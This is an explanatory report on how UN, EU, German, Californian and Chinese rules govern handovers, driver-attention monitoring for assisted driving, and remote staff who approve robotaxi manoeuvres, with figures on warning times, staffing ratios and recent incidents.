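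The regulation has no numerical measure for the best place to stop. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that other "soft" requirements in Regulation 157, such as the duty to aim for stable movement within the lane, have no strict measure, so manufacturers have to show how the system responds in relevant scenarios. For stopping, this gap is probably unavoidable, since no drafter could rank every possible place to stop on every road. But two approval authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same stop was good enough.

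Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a minimum risk manoeuvre leaves a car in the least risky state available at the time, which is not necessarily a safe one. They cite earlier work in which the acceptability of such stops depends on how often they happen, how dangerous the stopping place is and how readily the situation gets resolved. On this view, an occasional stop in a live lane could be tolerable if somebody moved the car quickly, but frequent stops there would not be.

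The rules neglect the last of these factors most. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards describe how a car should come to a stop but contain very little on what should happen next, and nothing on how to remove a car that is too faulty to continue. Their article concerns private cars more highly automated than Level 3, which a remote operator may help, but the gap matters for Level 3 cars too. Under Regulation 157, a person has to drive the car away after the manoeuvre. If the car stopped because its driver did not respond, she may be the only person in it. A driver who was asleep will probably wake up and move the car, but one who has had a stroke cannot, and the regulation's provisions on the manoeuvre do not require the car to call for help.

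### When the system does not recognise its limits

Every step so far, apart from the driver's own actions, depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. If it misses a problem, the sequence never starts. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to return control. The manufacturer must list the types of situation that will produce a transition demand, and the car must check itself continuously for failures and for any loss of sensor range.

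Self-checks are good at finding broken parts, but a system can also reach its limits with every part working. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might need to stop. Many are failures or changes in conditions, such as a software error, sudden fog or ice, and others involve leaving the operational design domain. A separate group covers things the designers had not considered, and so could not easily write checks for. It includes hazards that exceed the values assumed in the design, and combinations of events that nobody imagined or that engineers dismissed as too unlikely.

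The regulation's definition of an unplanned event shows the same difficulty, as it covers situations that are unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". A fallen load fits this description, but a sinkhole probably does not. The duty to recognise all situations still applies to the sinkhole, but a manufacturer can hardly declare it, or an authority test for it, unless somebody has thought of it.

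The regulation also has safeguards that do not require the system to know that it has reached a limit. The car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where the text gives no specific figure, the car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. It must also keep trying when it cannot fully avoid a collision. The drafters accepted that some collisions would fall outside the cases they had specified, but they did not allow the system to switch itself off when it faced one. The car therefore cannot return control to the driver half a second before an unavoidable crash.

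These safeguards make a missed limit less dangerous, but they rely on the same sensors and software that missed it. A car that mistakes a white trailer for the sky will not brake for it, even if the law requires it to. Level 2 drivers are supposed to catch such mistakes, though they often don't. Level 3 removes this protection, so designers have to show that the system is good enough without it.

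### The cars that reached customers

Only a few manufacturers have offered cars of this kind. Honda leased about a hundred Legend saloons with a traffic-jam feature in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, as an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and BMW offered a similar option on the 7 Series from 2024. Drive Pilot at first worked only up to 60 km/h, but Mercedes later raised the limit to 95 km/h. At that speed, a car that waited ten seconds for the driver to respond and then braked at 4 m/s² would take about 17 seconds and 351 metres to stop.

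These products have not reached a mass market. Mercedes reportedly left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class in early 2026 because demand was weak and the system was expensive to build. A feature that works only on some motorways, in good conditions and below a certain speed may not be worth much to a buyer who can get hands-free Level 2 driving for less. So few cars are in use that there has been little chance to learn how ordinary owners respond to real transition demands after months of practice.

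### The newer UN regulation

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways, whereas the new Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in general. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, so the new regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless too many of them object. UN News therefore understated the wait when it reported about a month.

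The new regulation distinguishes features that need a "fallback user" to take over when asked (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2), as *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". The sequence is much the same as in Regulation 157, but "mitigated" is a more modest term than that regulation's "minimum" and perhaps more accurate.

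The larger change is in how manufacturers will prove that their systems are safe. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after sale. This suits a regulation that has to cover everything from a private car on a motorway to a robotaxi in a city, because a warning time that works for one could be meaningless for the other. But outsiders need much more expertise to find the weak point in a safety case than to time a ten-second warning.

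Some details from Regulation 157 have carried over into the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment to the parallel global rules, proposed in May 2026, that set a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback to a mitigated risk condition. The amendment also described the gaze check in terms of looking at the area relevant to the driving task. An April proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have divided this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. A user might need to have looked at one or several of these zones, depending on the feature and the situation. Requiring several would improve on a single glance ahead, given how few drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment checked over their shoulder before changing lane.

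The drafters have also returned to whether a Level 3 system may hand over to Level 2. In December 2025 Germany and the United Kingdom proposed that an automated system could fall back to assisted driving, according to a list of drafting papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Regulation 157 forbids this when it happens automatically. A driver who has just looked up from a book might steer better with some help, but she could also see the wheel moving, conclude that the car is still driving and stop paying attention.

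Where the vehicle should stop has also been difficult to settle. Draft guidance had suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE objected that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs also records another SAE paper, which noted that the draft regulation did not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a vehicle that had stopped in one. If that wording is still in the regulation, a car that stops in the fast lane could count as having completed its fallback.

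The guidance was still a draft when the working party scheduled it for its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the forum's experts have asked for authority to prepare at least two more rounds of amendments to Regulation 185.

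## How assisted-driving systems must check that the driver is paying attention

A Level 2 car has to check that the driver is supervising it now, because it may not detect a broken-down car ahead, while a Level 3 car has to check only that the driver could take over if asked. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires a Level 2 car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes for as long as the system is on, and to stop if the driver ignores its warnings.

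### Hands and eyes

Assisted driving in Europe previously came under Regulation 79, on steering equipment, which required a car to check only that somebody was holding the wheel. The required response was slow, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by Mütze (2024), who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an independent road-safety organisation in Brussels. A driver who let go of the wheel got a visual warning within 15 seconds and a sound within 30. After a minute the system switched itself off, by which time a car at 120 km/h would have travelled two kilometres. Switching off was also an odd response to a driver who had let go, because it left nobody steering. Some drivers could fool the sensor by fixing a weight to the wheel.

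Regulation 171 keeps the check on the driver's hands and adds one on her eyes. A driver counts as "motorically disengaged" when she takes her hands off the wheel, and as "visually disengaged" when her gaze or head turns away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer decides which areas matter, but it may not include the dashboard. Mütze says that ETSC proposed this exclusion because touchscreens now show driving information alongside music and apps. If the whole screen counted as relevant, a driver looking at it to choose a playlist would not count as visually disengaged.

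The checks also limit what the system may do. It cannot switch on unless it can monitor the driver. If it temporarily loses track of where she is looking, it must not take the car out of its lane. It also may not start a manoeuvre while it is warning her to pay attention.

### The warning clock

The regulation describes three kinds of warning. A hands-on request needs only a visual signal at first. An eyes-on request normally adds a sound or vibration, since a driver looking elsewhere may miss a symbol on a display. A direct control alert requires the driver to take over the steering immediately, and sometimes the speed as well. She can satisfy it only by driving without assistance.

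Suppose the commuter is travelling faster than 10 km/h and looks down at her phone. The car must issue an eyes-on request by the time she has looked away for five seconds. If she keeps reading, it must make the request more insistent within another three seconds and issue a direct control alert within five seconds of that first escalation. Within ten seconds of the same escalation, it must start its "driver unavailability response" and bring itself to a safe stop.

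The warning sequence is slower when the driver takes her hands off the wheel. The car must make its first request after five seconds, but it may wait another five if it can confirm that she is watching the road. If she doesn't respond, it must escalate the warning within ten seconds and begin stopping within ten more.

| Latest time for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road |
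|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Escalated request | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | not required | not required |
| Car begins to stop | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

A manufacturer may skip stages or start with a stronger warning, so a real car can escalate much faster than this. If the driver has let go of the wheel and looked away, both timers run, and the one for her eyes triggers a stop first. Cars that can propose or start lane changes must also be able to move, if it is safe, to a slower lane or an emergency lane when they stop on a motorway.

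At 130 km/h, a car using the longest times permitted would travel 181 metres before the first eyes-on request and 650 metres before it began to stop. If the commuter is doing 70 mph and looks at her phone when the broken-down car is 150 metres ahead, she will reach it just before the first request is due. These time limits are not meant to prevent that crash. The regulation separately requires the car to have automatic emergency braking, and the system must try to avoid any collision it detects.

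Mütze argued before the vote that five seconds was too long. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. He preferred a two-second limit or, failing that, the 3.5 seconds in the EU's rules on distraction warnings. The drafters apparently got five seconds by simplifying those rules, which allow 1.5 extra seconds in exceptional situations. Mütze pointed out that this made the exceptional limit the normal one.

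He is right about that, but the two-second finding may not fully apply to assisted driving. An ordinary car can drift out of its lane while the driver looks away, whereas a Level 2 car usually keeps steering. A two-second limit would also produce many more warnings, and the IIHS study of Tesla drivers suggests that people who get frequent reminders learn to respond to them without thinking. I expect 3.5 seconds would be better than five, though nobody seems to have compared the two limits in assisted cars.

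### Short glances and lockouts

Under Regulation 171, the driver must look back at a relevant area for at least 200 milliseconds to reset the warning clock, and for longer if the situation requires it. When reading, the eye rests on one spot for about 200 milliseconds.

Under this minimum alone, a driver could repeatedly look at her phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96 per cent of the journey looking at the phone without ever receiving an eyes-on request. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away from the road. It suggests requiring a longer look back at the road each time, or warning the driver immediately, but it sets no limit on the number of glances. A limit matters for systems like Ford's BlueCruise, which has a distraction timer that drivers can reset.

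The rule on lockouts is weaker. The manufacturer must have a way to lock out a driver who neglects the road for long periods, but the lockout is compulsory only once her neglect has caused the car to start stopping itself (an "unavailability response") at least twice. The lockout then lasts only until she restarts the car.

A driver who looks up after 17 seconds every time will never trigger the compulsory lockout, and neither would the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study. The lockout stops drivers who don't respond at all, but the more common problem is probably drivers who respond promptly and then go back to their phones. A manufacturer can choose a stricter threshold, but it has a reason not to, because doing so would annoy customers.

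### What a camera cannot see

Regulation 171 defines disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely, and to intervene. But the system monitors where her hands are and where she is looking. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The system will therefore treat a driver as engaged if she looks straight ahead while thinking about an argument at work.

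The drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment had their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel, so they would have passed both of Regulation 171's checks.

Checking gaze is still better than checking hands alone, but gaze is harder to measure. Mütze noted doubts about whether cameras work equally well for all drivers and in all conditions. The regulation also requires a strategy for drivers who have given no input for a long time, such as checking whether they are drowsy. A drowsiness check should catch some drivers who are staring ahead half asleep, but not drivers who are alert but preoccupied.

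The other way to keep drivers engaged is to make sure they know what the car cannot do. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, free of charge and in language a non-technical reader can understand. Their consumer documentation must not mislead people about what the system can do or how automated it is. Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* describes a broader duty to explain the limits in advertising and at dealerships, but the clause gives documents, videos and website materials as examples.

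The introduction to the regulation says only that companies "should" avoid marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that Tesla sold its Level 2 system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name is much closer to what the law says the system does. But UNECE accepts that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material they receive.

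### Letting go of the wheel

The original regulation left numbered paragraphs blank for two features, hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts itself. Industry had wanted both for years. Bocharov's (2021) slides on the UN's vehicle rules list them among carmakers' main requests, along with permission to use assisted driving in more places and to let it control the car more dynamically.

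In the original version, the system may change lanes only if the driver commands it or confirms a proposal. The system must have a good reason for proposing a manoeuvre and must give her enough time to answer. Even after she agrees, it must check that the reason still applies and that the lane is clear. If she doesn't answer, the car stays in its lane.

With a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car notifies the driver of what it is about to do and then does it unless she intervenes. The original text already set a notice period of at least three seconds "where possible". An attentive driver can probably stop an unwanted overtake in that time, but one whose mind has wandered may not realise that she needs to. Under the older arrangement, her inattention would have prevented the overtake.

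The first set of changes, the 01 series of amendments, settled some of the details the regulation had left open. It became binding on 26 September 2025, after none of the countries applying the regulation objected within six months (United Nations, 2025). ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) explains that the amendments allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, and allowed the system to start lane changes while drivers' hands were on it, but both only on motorways. During hands-off driving, the car withholds the hands-on requests it would otherwise make, so it relies more on checking the driver's eyes.

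According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the 02 series goes further by letting the system start manoeuvres such as overtaking on any road, including city streets, while the driver's hands are on the wheel, and on motorways even when they are off it. It also strengthens the requirements for monitoring and warning the driver. The working party on automated vehicles approved the text in January 2026, and the World Forum's committee for the 1958 Agreement adopted it in June, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records.

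The 02 series has been adopted, but it cannot bind anyone before late December 2026 because countries have six months to object. It will probably take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives that month as the expected start date for the rules for driverless vehicles from the same session.

Older approvals will remain useful for some time after that. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists late changes, including a date of 1 September 2029 for countries to stop accepting certain approvals. A related draft, also summarised there, applied this date to systems approved under the preceding series that allow hands-off driving on "highway-like" roads.

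The draft defined the new category, highway-like roads, as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, these roads are open to pedestrians and cyclists, so the draft added a test with a bicycle travelling along the road. A driver with her hands in her lap might be slow to respond to a hazard as rare as a cyclist on a fast dual carriageway.

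In May 2026, China's expert said that the category did not fit his country's road classification, and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. France's expert noted that the drafters had intended the category only for the 02 series, although a proposed supplement would also have added it to the 01 series (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). The working party sent an amended version of that supplement to a vote in November 2026, along with a supplement to the original regulation. The second supplement would reword the provisions on gaze and lockouts and add a statement that regulators should keep reviewing the rules in light of data (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

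### The argument over hands-off driving

When the working party approved the 02 series, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but said that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. Drivers can already confuse the two, and a car that overtakes by itself while their hands are off the wheel may make this more likely.

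ETSC objects for similar reasons, and its case against turning operators into supervisors is much the same as Bainbridge's. It also argues that the main safeguard in the 02 series, a check that the driver is looking ahead, cannot detect whether she is thinking about the road. This is hard to dispute, since UNECE makes the same point in its own introduction.

Removing the hands-on requirement probably adds little to the time a driver needs to grab the wheel, which is the quick part of a takeover. It may do more harm by taking away the steering, which, even when light, gives the driver something to do and reminds her that she is driving. But the Volvo results suggest that holding the wheel does not guarantee that a driver stays engaged, so the loss could be smaller than objectors fear. Experiments with hands-off systems mostly compare supervising drivers with people driving manually. To settle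 the matter, researchers would need to compare hands-off with hands-on supervision over months of ordinary use.

China and Norway asked for a different kind of evidence in January 2026. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending the regulation again. The chair of the task force that wrote the amendments replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from all delegations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026).

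I don't think the task force's answer addresses the question. If a new version of the regulation allows drivers to do less, regulators need to know how well drivers were supervising under the old one. The 01 series had been binding for less than four months when the working party approved the 02 series, which left little time for incident reports to accumulate. The task force has since paused its work while it waits for proposals and for feedback on how the regulation works in practice. It would have been better to wait for that feedback before approving the 02 series.

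Industry argues partly that more assistance could mean fewer crashes. Bocharov's slides list speeding, following too closely, driver disengagement and poor judgement as major causes of accidents, and a system that keeps its distance and observes the speed limit could plausibly help with some of them. Regulation 171 requires the system to control its speed according to the limit it detects or a maximum set by the driver. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, contributed to the regulation and welcomed it as an advance in safety. But Cicchino found no convincing evidence that the Level 2 systems in her American data prevented crashes. Supporters also want common rules so that a manufacturer can sell one design in many countries.

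Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made a stronger case in January 2025, arguing that the 01 series added the technical requirements needed to make hands-free driving safe and proposing that cars with such features under the older steering regulation should have to meet them too (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2025). On this view, hands-off cars are coming to the roads anyway, and the choice is between a common standard with gaze monitoring and weaker or less consistent approvals.

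European approvals partly support this. *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*, by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, says that BMW already had permission for hands-off motorway driving combined with automated lane changes. Ford obtained permission for BlueCruise through Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology.

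RDW has since given Tesla's system provisional approval, valid at first only in the Netherlands. By 12 June 2026, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted it. That day, ETSC wrote to the transport ministers of most other EU countries, urging them to ask for evidence before doing the same. ETSC thinks member states may vote on an EU-wide authorisation on 15 December 2026. It complains in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that the committee meets behind closed doors, although its vote would decide whether to allow hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres in urban and rural areas.

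If ETSC has described the system correctly, it would go beyond what the 02 series allows, which expects drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in towns. This also weakens the argument that common rules will replace exemptions. A manufacturer that can get more approved through an exemption has little reason to accept the limits that the World Forum spent years negotiating.

### Monitoring rules elsewhere

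The European Union separately requires new cars, with or without assisted driving, to warn distracted drivers. Above 50 km/h, the car must normally respond within 3.5 seconds, sooner than Regulation 171 requires. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it may wait six seconds, although pedestrians and cyclists are most likely to be nearby at these speeds. At almost 50 km/h, the car would travel about 80 metres in that time.

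The EU rule also has a large gap, as Mütze explains. It requires the car to detect only long glances towards the driver's lap or feet, so a compliant car can miss a driver using a touchscreen or a dashboard-mounted phone. A commuter with both systems might get a warning after 3.5 seconds if her phone is in her lap, but only after five seconds if it is next to the speedometer. The best rule would combine the EU's shorter limit with Regulation 171's broader definition of looking away.

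Separate rules cover drowsiness. In March 2026 the World Forum adopted Regulation 182, based on an EU requirement for cars to detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver. The vote was 35 to 0, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*.

Consumer tests can set a higher standard than the law, because a manufacturer is free to accept a bad score. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, began grading assisted driving in 2020. It weighed how much a system helped the driver against how well the system kept the driver engaged, so a capable system with poor monitoring could not earn a high grade. Tesla's Model 3 was graded "Moderate" that year, despite strong technical performance. This scoring addresses the tendency of drivers to supervise less as assistance improves. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol*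 (2026) is the current version of the test.

IIHS rates the safeguards in Level 2 systems in the United States. It checks whether a system monitors both the driver's gaze and hands, escalates its warnings quickly, and locks the driver out for the rest of the drive if they do not respond. Its criteria also require the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change, so a car that did everything the 02 series allows would fail that one. In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", only one "acceptable" and none "good". Carmakers would rather keep such tests separate from the law. Their international association, OICA, said so in recent comments on the drowsiness rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

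China is writing a mandatory national standard for assisted driving. Its industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing the standard. Regulation 171 does not bind China, so China can choose its own warning times and leave out hands-off driving if it finds the evidence unconvincing.

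The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring, so manufacturers can decide whether to track the driver's eyes, how long to wait before a warning, and whether to lock out drivers who ignore it. NHTSA can still intervene, as it did before Tesla's 2023 recall over Autopilot's driver-engagement controls, but it has no five-second limit to test cars against before they go on sale.

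## Remote staff who approve manoeuvres without driving

A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to, so when it cannot work out how to continue, it refers the question to a person in a control room. That person has probably not been watching the journey and often cannot steer the car. Suppose the commuter is in the back of a robotaxi when a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car can only get past by crossing a solid white line, which the traffic rules forbid, so somebody has to decide whether it may do so.

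### Advice, approval and remote driving

A remote worker could look at the camera images and tell the car that the van is parked and will not move soon. The car would still decide what to do with this advice. She could instead approve a manoeuvre that the car may not carry out without her permission, such as crossing the line. The car would still steer and brake. SAE's taxonomy classifies advice and help of this kind as remote assistance, not remote driving, in which a person elsewhere performs some or all of the driving task in real time.

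When remote staff only advise the automated system, it still does all the driving, so the company behind it is responsible for both how the car drives and the advice its staff give. A person who approves manoeuvres can also be negligent in doing so, so Germany requires the vehicle's registered keeper to insure that person's liability (Library of Congress, 2021). The keeper also remains liable to crash victims. A remote driver has much the same responsibility as a driver in the car, but works from slightly delayed video.

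### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021, before there were any international rules. It covers Level 4 vehicles in operating areas approved by the authorities. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the design had no driver or remote driving but included a "technical supervisor", in line with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. That treaty assumes that every moving vehicle has a driver.

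The supervisor must be a natural person. She can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle, but she does not have to watch the journey continuously. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets out what should happen when a robotaxi meets a delivery van.

The car first enters a "minimal-risk state", because it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, a parliamentary committee changed the definition of this state to require the vehicle to stop in the safest place possible. The car then proposes a manoeuvre, such as driving round the van, and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation. If she approves, the car carries out the manoeuvre itself; otherwise it stays where it is. She may also specify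 a different manoeuvre, but the car must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone.

Under UN Regulation 157, a car requests a takeover while it is still moving and stops only if nobody responds. The German robotaxi stops before sending a request to its supervisor, who can then take a minute to study the street. This is a large advantage over a takeover at speed, when the car could travel two kilometres in that minute.

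The bill also requires the car to signal that it needs a decision with a "sufficient time reserve", but gives no figure. A figure matters less for a car that has already stopped than for one moving on a motorway. But another provision lets the car request instructions when some other problem prevents it from driving by itself, and does not expressly require it to stop first. The time needed would then depend on how far the car is from the problem and how long the supervisor needs to understand it, and the bill leaves both to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

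The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), treats approval as permission, not a command. The automated system remains responsible for judging from the traffic around it at that moment whether to carry out the manoeuvre, and for doing so safely. If a cyclist comes round the van just after the supervisor clicks "approve", the car must wait. This is sensible because the car can detect the cyclist sooner than someone watching a video feed.

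The car must go into the minimal-risk state in several other situations, including when it reaches the edge of its operating area, develops a fault or loses its secure radio link. The radio-link rule prevents a car from driving on without a supervisor after its connection breaks, but it also means that a failure of the mobile network could stop every car in a district at once.

### What the supervisor does after a stop

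The German rules partly fill the gap Kröger and Brettin found concerning what should happen after a vehicle stops. Under the bill, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take the steps needed to protect traffic. The ordinance requires her to investigate why the car stopped, and whether it needed to, before she lets it continue. She must also record the result. A vehicle without ordinary driving controls can leave the minimal-risk state only if she initiates the change.

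If a defect caused the stop, someone has to drive the vehicle manually until it has been repaired, rather than just approve a manoeuvre. Above walking pace, the driver must sit in the vehicle. At walking pace, the driver may use a remote control within six metres of the vehicle, and the manufacturer must ensure that it does not work from further away. A supervisor in a distant control room therefore cannot move a faulty robotaxi and has to send somebody to it.

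If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the operator must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor later uses the stored data to investigate. The ordinance doesn't define "immediately" in minutes. In a city, how quickly the vehicle is removed may depend mostly on how close the nearest recovery crew is.

### Who may be a supervisor

A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also complete the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the right class. The authorities check her criminal and driving records, and more than three penalty points disqualify her.

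These are demanding requirements for someone who may spend much of the day deciding whether cars can drive round delivery vans. An engineering degree could help her understand a brake fault, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether a van driver is about to pull out. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued in its response to the planned ordinance, *Stellungnahme Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), that large fleets need to divide the work among specialists. It objected to requiring technical qualifications for support staff because this would make hiring harder without making the cars safer.

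The ordinance now lets a supervisor delegate tasks to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They need no degree, but the manufacturer must retrain them at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Anyone who approves manoeuvres also needs a driving licence. The annual test probably matters more than the degree, because a worker who handles a serious fault only once in two years would otherwise get almost no practice at it.

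The ordinance sets no limit on how many vehicles one supervisor may look after. Instead, before an authority approves the operating area, the keeper must show that someone can at all times switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer assured. A keeper with too few staff could therefore lose its approval, but the authority has to decide for itself how many staff are enough.

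The industry is still worried about staffing. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) asks the government to make technical supervision practical for larger operations. There is little experience to draw on, because Level 4 vehicles had not reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026, according to the Bundestag research service's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). Many German cities were running trials in public transport, but these are a poor guide to staffing because the ordinance requires permanent monitoring during testing, with a supervisor on site.

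### Rules in the EU and California

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, describes a similar role called the "remote intervention operator". The operator may change the vehicle's route, ask it to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while at a standstill. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. But the operator "shall not drive", and the automated system performs the driving task throughout.

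The main difference is that Germany requires a supervisor, whereas the EU definition applies only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator. In that case, the manufacturer must document what triggers a request to the operator and how the operator interacts with the vehicle. The definition does not mention a degree or a licence. Member states may still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic, so Germany can continue to require a supervisor.

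The EU also limits registrations of these vehicles to 1,500 of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves, but left the definition of the remote operator unchanged. For self-parking cars, it requires the operating manual to name every role needed for safe operation and the people responsible. The same rule would be useful for robotaxis.

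The UN's terms are less settled. The text behind Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The proposal would add separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention to the next version. Without them, two authorities could apply the same requirement to different people.

In July 2025 the German government issued a separate ordinance that lets a person outside a vehicle steer it, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. An operator in Germany could therefore use both remote driving and remote staff who only approve manoeuvres, but each arrangement has its own permits and staff requirements.

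California regulates remote staff through the permits it gives companies. Since 2018, a company testing cars with nobody inside has had to maintain a communication link with a remote operator who holds a suitable driving licence. The state's rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles revised in 2026, distinguish remote drivers, who perform the driving task, from remote assistants, who only help the automated system. California's robotaxi rules therefore allow for remote driving, which the EU's definition excludes.

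A separate California law, which took effect in July 2026, requires driverless cars to have a voice link that lets police and firefighters reach a remote operator. The department's new rules reportedly give companies 30 seconds to answer such calls. This is more precise than Germany's "sufficient time reserve", but it applies to calls from emergency workers, not to requests from the cars.

### How many cars one person can help

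Robotaxi companies used to reveal very little about their remote staff. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs the largest American service, gave figures to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the companies' use of such staff. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for about every 43 cars, although some cars would have been parked or charging. About half the assistants worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

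Waymo reported a typical connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to a remote driver but hardly at all to someone answering a question from a stopped car. These figures cover only the signal's travel time, not how long a car waits for an answer. Markey complained that companies would not disclose how often their cars request help, which one would need to know to judge whether 70 people are enough.

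Waymo says its assistants answer questions and suggest routes but do not drive the cars. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can drive a car directly at low speed if other options fail. SAE's definitions count only the Tesla worker as a driver, and only while they are driving the car directly, though a passenger would probably not notice the difference between the two kinds of help.

In November 2023, the chief executive of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi service, said that its cars were receiving remote help for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. At that rate, one person working without a pause could serve 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, so each would have been busy for 30 to 80 per cent of the time. This leaves some room for busy periods, provided that the cars do not all need help at once.

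On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, and the requests built up into a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service and later changed the software to give cars information about power cuts and have them cross such junctions more decisively.

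A limit on the number of cars per assistant would not necessarily have prevented this, because a ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when hundreds of cars meet the same problem. Requiring companies to show how they would cope with their worst hour would be more useful. Waymo's remedy relieves the staff by reducing the number of questions, but it also leaves the car to make more of these decisions without a person checking them.

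A quick answer can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB described the exchange in a preliminary report from its investigation into Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in the city.

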